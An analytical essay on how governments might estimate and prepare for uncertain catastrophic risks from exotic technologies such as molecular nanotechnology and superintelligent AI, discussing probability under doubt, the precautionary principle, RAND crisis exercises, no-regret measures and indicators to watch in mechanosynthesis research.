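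According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that small. Los Alamos scientists who studied whether a nuclear bomb could set fire to the atmosphere were more modest. They ruled the danger out but still called further work "highly desirable", according to *Twelve risks that threaten human civilisation*.

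The same reasoning applies to anyone who dismisses exotic technology with certainty. In 2001, a reader might have been 80 per cent sure that Smalley's argument against molecular assemblers was sound, and given assemblers a 30 per cent chance of working if it was not. The right overall estimate was then 6 per cent rather than zero.

Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument also lowers very high estimates. Suppose somebody argues that a superintelligence would have a 99 per cent chance of inventing a decisive weapon within a year. A reader who thinks the argument is as likely to be flawed as sound, and who would otherwise put the chance at 10 per cent, should settle on about 55 per cent. Very confident forecasts of disaster and very confident dismissals both need arguments with almost no chance of being wrong.

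Estimates in the middle change much less. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the three-step calculation of 3 per cent is badly misconceived. If the true figure would then be 10 per cent, the combined estimate is 4.4 per cent; if it would be 0.5 per cent, the combined estimate is 2.5 per cent. Doubting an argument doesn't make the opposite conclusion likely, so a critic who finds a flaw still needs other evidence to choose a new number.

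Independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce the problem. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would evaporate. If the black holes didn't evaporate, they would also be unable to lose their electric charge, so the Earth and other bodies could stop them more easily. If both arguments were wrong, the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars would still rule out fast-growing black holes. The case that some molecular machines are possible has similar support, because the evidence from living cells and CBN's microscope would stand even if Drexler's calculations were wrong. The case that one owner would gain lasting power lacks comparable independent support.

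### Why a convincing scenario is hard to give

Sceptics often ask for a detailed account of how AI would cause a catastrophe and are unimpressed by the answers. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, gives three reasons why a good answer is hard to provide:

1. A complete and convincing recipe for destroying the world would itself be dangerous, so responsible people should not write or publish one.
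2. A strong enough warning would make people act, and the disaster might then not happen.
3. If people can describe every step of a plan, it doesn't need superhuman intelligence.

Nielsen thinks these obstacles would exist whether the danger was real or "total baloney". If so, the lack of a convincing scenario is only weak evidence against the danger and no evidence for it.

His reasons apply unevenly to nanotechnology. Drexler and Freitas published in great detail, so fear of helping an attacker didn't keep the whole subject vague. The third reason also depends on what counts as describing a plan. People can describe a nanofactory without knowing how to carry out most of the reactions. A superintelligence might be able to fill those gaps, but sceptics doubt that they can be filled.

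The conjunction fallacy makes the difficulty worse. Readers need details to test a claim, but each added detail makes the scenario less likely to happen exactly as described. A better approach is to give one detailed scenario, so that experts can look for errors, and to estimate the probability of the general claim separately.

Nielsen divides the general claim into parts that people can discuss without imagining a godlike AI. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy way to destroy the world that humanity hasn't found. A disaster would also require an AI able to find the recipe, safeguards that fail to keep it from people, and somebody willing and able to use it. He gives no probabilities, but he is very worried that such recipes exist and that AI could soon discover them. Many of the people he asked couldn't imagine that one was possible, while quite a few scientists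 with broad knowledge of technology found it plausible. Estimates for technologies that nobody has described may therefore differ enormously on the first question, whether the technology is possible.

An AI that obeyed its users could still give one of them such a recipe. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that people have wrongly dismissed the wider danger because they find a rogue AI implausible. A low estimate of the risk of AI takeover doesn't imply a low estimate of the total risk from exotic technology.

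Nielsen also dislikes the phrase "probability of doom", because he has heard people at AI companies use it as though their own decisions had no effect on the outcome. The objection is fair for any single figure, including the 3 per cent. For example, the 20 per cent chance that one owner would gain lasting power should be lower if companies tell governments about dangerous discoveries than if they keep them secret. Anthropic and OpenAI did tell governments about their cryptographic findings.

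## Acting while feasibility is unknown

Governments have to decide what to prepare for before they know whether exotic technologies will work, and waiting to find out is also a decision. Philosophers argued about this problem nearly twenty years ago, when molecular nanotechnology was attracting a lot of ethical debate even though nobody had built any.

### If and then

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, thought that ethicists were wasting their time on such machines. In *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007), he objected to arguments that move from what might be possible to what people must deal with now. In one of his examples, if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for global abundance and reorganise the economy. He argued that readers soon forget the "if", and an improbable future starts to look inevitable.

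His practical case has three premises:

1. Ethical attention is scarce.
2. Attention to remote technologies comes at the expense of present ones.
3. Present technologies deserve it more, because their problems are real.

Nordmann wanted ethicists to look instead at technologies such as the electrodes that doctors already implant in patients' brains, which can change their mood at the flick of a switch. *Against nanoethics*, a post on Richard Jones's blog, explains his complaint in terms of opportunity cost.

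The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that people should work on whatever protects or creates the most value, however speculative the topic, and should prepare for a bad enough outcome even if it is very unlikely. A 1 per cent chance of harming a million people means 10,000 expected victims, which is worse than certain harm to 1,000. She also warned that if ethicists avoided speculation, scientists would have no ethical guidance about where their research might lead.

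Roache can accept Nordmann's first premise. The second is partly testable, and critics of AI doom warnings make the same assumption. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI poses risks today. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed 10,800 people headlines about AI as a catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits. Participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe. According to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, people stayed alert to present harms even after reading apocalyptic warnings. The premise therefore looks wrong about the public's concern, but it may still be right about specialists, since an ethicist who spends a year on nanofactories can't spend the same year on brain implants.

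The third premise depends on being able to tell which futures are incredible, and Nordmann's examples show how hard that is. He criticised Bostrom for writing in 2006 that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Twenty years later, AI is proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and it would have been sensible to start preparing in 2006. Nordmann also made fun of a forecast about brain implants in a workshop's notes. Patients could spell out about five letters a minute in 2006, and the forecast extrapolated from that to the speed of natural speech by 2020. By 2023, implants had let two women who could no longer speak produce 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation, so the forecast was too optimistic but not absurd.

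Nordmann was still right that being unable to rule something out is a poor reason to expect it. Human immortality, another future on his list, looks as remote as ever. He also suggested judging whether an extrapolation is reasonable by checking whether it already guides funded research. By that test, mechanosynthesis deserves more attention now than in 2007, because the Canadian government helps fund CBN's experiments.

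Roache's argument needs one more number. The good that a piece of work does is roughly

p × L × r

where p is the chance of the disaster, L is the loss it would cause and r is the share of that loss the work would prevent. Suppose a new weapon has a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a year's work would prevent 1 per cent of the harm. A familiar danger has a 30 per cent chance of doing a tenth as much harm, and the same work would prevent 20 per cent of it. Working on the familiar danger does 20 times as much good. For a technology that nobody can describe, r may be close to zero.

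An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School similarly argues that examples of idealised technologies can produce theoretical knowledge but not practical recommendations. That goes a little too far, because some recommendations don't depend on a technology's details. But the more a proposal depends on guesses about how a machine would work, the less anyone should spend on it.

### Ignoring the unproven and obeying the enormous

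Ignoring a technology until somebody proves that it works can leave very little time to prepare for it. In August 1939, Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, more than three years before anyone produced a nuclear chain reaction. If Roosevelt had insisted on proof, he would have ignored the letter. The first proof that a bomb would work came in July 1945, three weeks before Hiroshima.

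Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that Einstein and Szilard had more than an intuition that an atomic bomb was possible, because they could explain which materials would split and how a reaction would run away. Their claim was unproven but well supported, and a rule that treats it like the death rays of the 1920s ignores useful information. Expertise in a neighbouring field can't replace this kind of detail. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, spoke "as an expert in explosives" when he said the bomb would never go off.

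The opposite rule is to multiply the size of each disaster by its probability and act on the largest result. Yudkowsky named the problem with this rule "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a quadrillion people if you refuse. Even if you put the chance that he can do it at one in a trillion, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, so under this rule you should pay. If you lower the probability, he can simply threaten more people.

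At such tiny probabilities, nobody can tell which choice is safer, because the stranger might kill only people who pay. One response is to ignore all probabilities below some limit, such as one in a million, but then the decision depends on how people divide up the danger. A disaster with a one-in-1,000 chance would be ignored if somebody split it into 10,000 scenarios with a one-in-10-million chance each. A better defence is to ask what evidence supports the probability, apart from the size of the stake, and whether the same reasoning would support doing the opposite.

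Worrying about nanotechnology isn't necessarily a case of Pascal's mugging. Even the sceptic in the earlier calculation ended up with a probability of 0.2 per cent, and householders insure against fires that have well under a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. It becomes Pascal's mugging if a supporter who has lost the argument about feasibility says that even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance would justify enormous sacrifices because every future generation is at stake.

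### Precaution on both sides

The precautionary principle looks like a compromise between these rules. Under the version governments adopted at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version does not require proof, but it does not specify how likely the damage has to be. A stronger version forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

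The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong version of the precautionary principle rules out every option, because precautions are risky too. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed nuclear power stations early and burned more coal instead. Three economists later estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

Both restricting and pursuing exotic technology carry serious risks. Banning mechanosynthesis might leave the field to secret military laboratories. Slowing AI down might let a less careful rival take the lead, but racing that rival might start a war. Some supporters of the precautionary principle would apply it only to credible threats, but the original dispute is over which threats are credible.

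The principle of preferring reversible options works best when only one option is irreversible. A government that holds off bombing a rival's data centres can reconsider next month, but it can't undo an attack. Its advisers may reply that losing the race would also be irreversible, so the decision depends largely on how confident they are that anyone can win it.

### How the belief creates danger

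RAND has studied how people reason about this under pressure, using two-hour exercises in which officials, researchers and people from industry respond to a crisis involving AGI. When Rich Girven of RAND described them, his team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times. The exercises are meant to prepare people rather than predict events.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six of these runs. The participants, advising the US president, first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had already reached AGI and asked for government support. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. This belief also affected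 how seriously participants considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those more worried about safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

Six role-playing exercises can't establish what caused what. Hawkish people may be more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage, and nobody was risking a real war. But the reasoning is easy to follow. Suppose a government thinks there is a chance q that its rival will gain permanent control, which would be a loss of D. An attack would prevent this but cost W. The government will want to attack if

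q × D > W

If the government thinks a war would be half as bad as permanent subjection, it will want to attack once q is above 50 per cent. The calculation depends only on what the government believes, so a mistaken belief could be enough to start a war, as Mitre warned.

Assuming that a decisive weapon is feasible is just as dangerous as assuming that it isn't. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler warns that if one power became sure of winning decisively, its adversary might see this as an existential threat that called for a pre-emptive strike. Officials and companies therefore add to the risk when they describe such a weapon as certain, perhaps to win funding. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI gives a lasting advantage, which would be a much better basis for policy than either assumption.

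### What late preparation costs

Assuming too little is feasible is also risky, because some preparations take longer than the warning is likely to last. Governments began serious work on the Chemical Weapons Convention around 1980, signed it in 1993 and brought it into force in 1997. If AI could develop a nanofactory in five to ten years, a treaty that also took about 17 years would come into force after the nanofactory was built.

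*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI, and reforms to slow-moving institutions, are feasible only if people start on them beforehand. Its example is the Cuban missile crisis, which would have lasted 31 hours if history had run ten times faster. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that the Americans would have chosen a far riskier course if they had needed to decide within 24 hours. AI advisers might help leaders think faster, but the leaders would still have to understand the advice and trust one another.

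*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem. International negotiations were too slow once the simulated crisis had begun, and governments depended on whatever information the AI developer chose to give them. The report recommends making agreements that can take effect quickly and using public funding and contracts to get more information from companies.

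### Measures that pay either way

Some measures are worth taking whether or not exotic technology is feasible. If a is a measure's benefit without the technology, b is its extra benefit if the technology works, and C is its cost, then its expected value is

a + (p × b) − C

where p is the chance that the technology works in time. If a is larger than C and b isn't negative, nobody has to settle p before acting. If a is zero, the measure is worthwhile only when p is larger than C/b. A $1 billion system for detecting airborne nanomachines that would save an expected $20 billion if they existed needs p to be above 5 per cent. Drawing up the plans for $20 million, if this secured a tenth of the benefit, would need only 1 per cent.

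Biological surveillance easily passes the first test. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants in which an AI-designed virus escaped and caused a pandemic. Participants ranked better surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need. The same systems would detect natural diseases, but they might miss nanomachines, which needn't contain any genetic material.

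Protecting power, water and communications is similarly useful. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is becoming essential to American infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks. Staff who can run a system by hand would help after a software failure, an ordinary cyberattack or an attack with an unfamiliar weapon. Frelinger and Mueller's plan for getting through the transition to AGI relies partly on this kind of resilience.

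| Measure | If exotic technology never works | If it works | Worth doing now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of who controls advanced AI | Makes coups harder | Makes secret weapons projects harder | Yes |
| Biological early warning | Catches natural and engineered diseases | May miss machines | Yes |
| Cyberdefence and manual back-ups | Limit attacks and accidents | Keep services running for longer | Yes |
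| Monitors and nets for airborne machines | Almost worthless | Possibly essential | Plans only |
| A ban on free-living replicators | Little benefit | Could prevent the worst accidents and deter some attackers | Draft it |
| Racing to build the first nanoweapon | Wastes money and may provoke a war | Might win a lead, or provoke a war sooner | No |

Measures that look safe can have a negative b. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties so nobody can monopolise it. This makes sense if the main danger is a coup, but wider access would make things worse if AI could give any user a cheap way to cause mass destruction. Spreading data centres and chip factories across several democracies would also make a monopoly harder, without giving everyone the same capabilities. Having inspectors check whom an AI system obeys would help in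 either case.

### Resilience and its limits

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI with electricity and the internet. Now they want to study how to remove bottlenecks as well as identify them. For example, if clinical trials delay new drugs, researchers should ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing.

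Their view supports the measures in the top half of the table without requiring anyone to predict a particular weapon. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands.

Nielsen objects that some recipes for ruin may be "dominant", meaning extremely hard to defend against, no matter what other technology exists. Resilience wouldn't help much against these, and the only protection might be to stop the research that leads to them. His extreme example is an easy recipe for making a large black hole on Earth, which he considers implausible. But he finds an easily made form of grey goo plausible, and notes that something similar has happened twice, when life began and when microbes filled the air with oxygen.

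Those precedents are weaker than they sound, because both changes took many millions of years and Freitas's calculations suggest that a prepared society could detect most runaway replicators in time to respond. Still, Nielsen shows that policy can't rely on resilience alone. If researchers found good evidence for a particular recipe, restricting that research would be worth considerable sacrifice, but restricting whole sciences because a recipe might exist would give up a lot on very little evidence.

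### Drexler's plan for a late change of course

Drexler doesn't think governments should race to build nanotechnology. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* proposes using AI to design and build defences quickly. Drexler accepts that rivals will keep competing for now, but he wants them to prepare detailed plans for changing course later, when nobody can be confident of winning and everybody has a lot to gain from peace.

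The plan relies on building far more defences than weapons. If ten interceptors are available for each missile, and each independently has an even chance of stopping it, about one missile in 1,000 gets through. An attacker would normally respond by building more missiles, so each side would also have to verify that the other wasn't doing this. Drexler thinks AI could help design inspections that show each side what it needs to know without exposing the other's remaining secrets. AI could also help negotiators find agreements too complicated for people to work out on their own.

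It would be difficult to reach the point where both countries have missile shields. A country that finished its shield first could attack without fearing retaliation, so its rival might strike while the shield was still under construction. To avoid this, the two sides would have to build in small, matching steps while AI was changing how much each step was worth. Inspectors could count interceptors but not an AI's discoveries. The country in the lead would also have to agree to stop competing just when it had most reason to expect to win. A mathematical model of the AGI race published by RAND suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

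These are good reasons not to rely on changing course late. The planning is still worth funding, because it costs little and the European exercises suggest that negotiators who start without preparation will be too slow. The planning would also be useful even if AI only made ordinary missiles and interceptors cheaper.

### Signs to watch

Decisions to spend more on the conditional measures should depend on observable evidence. For nanotechnology, CBN's published experiments are a starting point.

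| What to watch | CBN's published results | Would raise the weight | Would lower the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 84 to 97 per cent for each carbon step | 99.9 per cent over thousands of steps | Errors keep rising as structures grow |
| Reloadable tools | Each tool delivers one carbon pair | One tool delivers a hundred or more | Several laboratories try and fail |
| Throughput | One site at a time | Thousands of tips working unattended | Automation brings little gain |
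| Structure | Four-carbon chains attached to silicon | A moving part that comes off the surface | Finished parts stick or fall apart |
| Self-copying | None | A machine makes working parts of its successor | Key parts still need outside factories |

These thresholds are judgements, but people should agree on something like them in advance so that neither side can change the standard later. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a step fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a laboratory would need about 3,000 successes in a row. Higher throughput would make such tests practical. A thousand tips, each doing one step a second, could carry out the 35 million steps of Freitas's minimal machine in about ten hours, although a single error might still ruin the product.

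Independent replication would be stronger evidence than another success at CBN. Forecasts of fast development would deserve more weight if an AI-run laboratory reproduced in a few months what had taken CBN's staff years, or if AI reliably predicted which reactions would work before anyone tried them. They would deserve less if new AI models kept improving at mathematics while the chemistry progressed no faster.

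The size of the change should depend on how much more likely a sign is if the technology is coming than if it isn't. In the earlier example, the chance that a machine is possible and that AI builds it soon enough was 15 per cent. Suppose reloadable tools have an 80 per cent chance of appearing within five years if the machine is on its way, and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. The 15 per cent should then rise to about 41 per cent if the tools appear in that time, and fall to about 4 per cent if they don't.

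That assumes somebody would announce them. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. If CBN's researchers suddenly stopped publishing, they might have run out of money or found something a government wanted to keep secret. Governments should therefore also watch what laboratories buy, whom they hire and whether they stop filing patents, and should require AI companies to report discoveries that could lead to new weapons.

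The arrival of reloadable tools would be a sensible time to begin treaty talks. Self-copying machinery would be closer, but most of the engineering would remain, so negotiators might have years. If they waited until a machine had copied itself, they might have only weeks.
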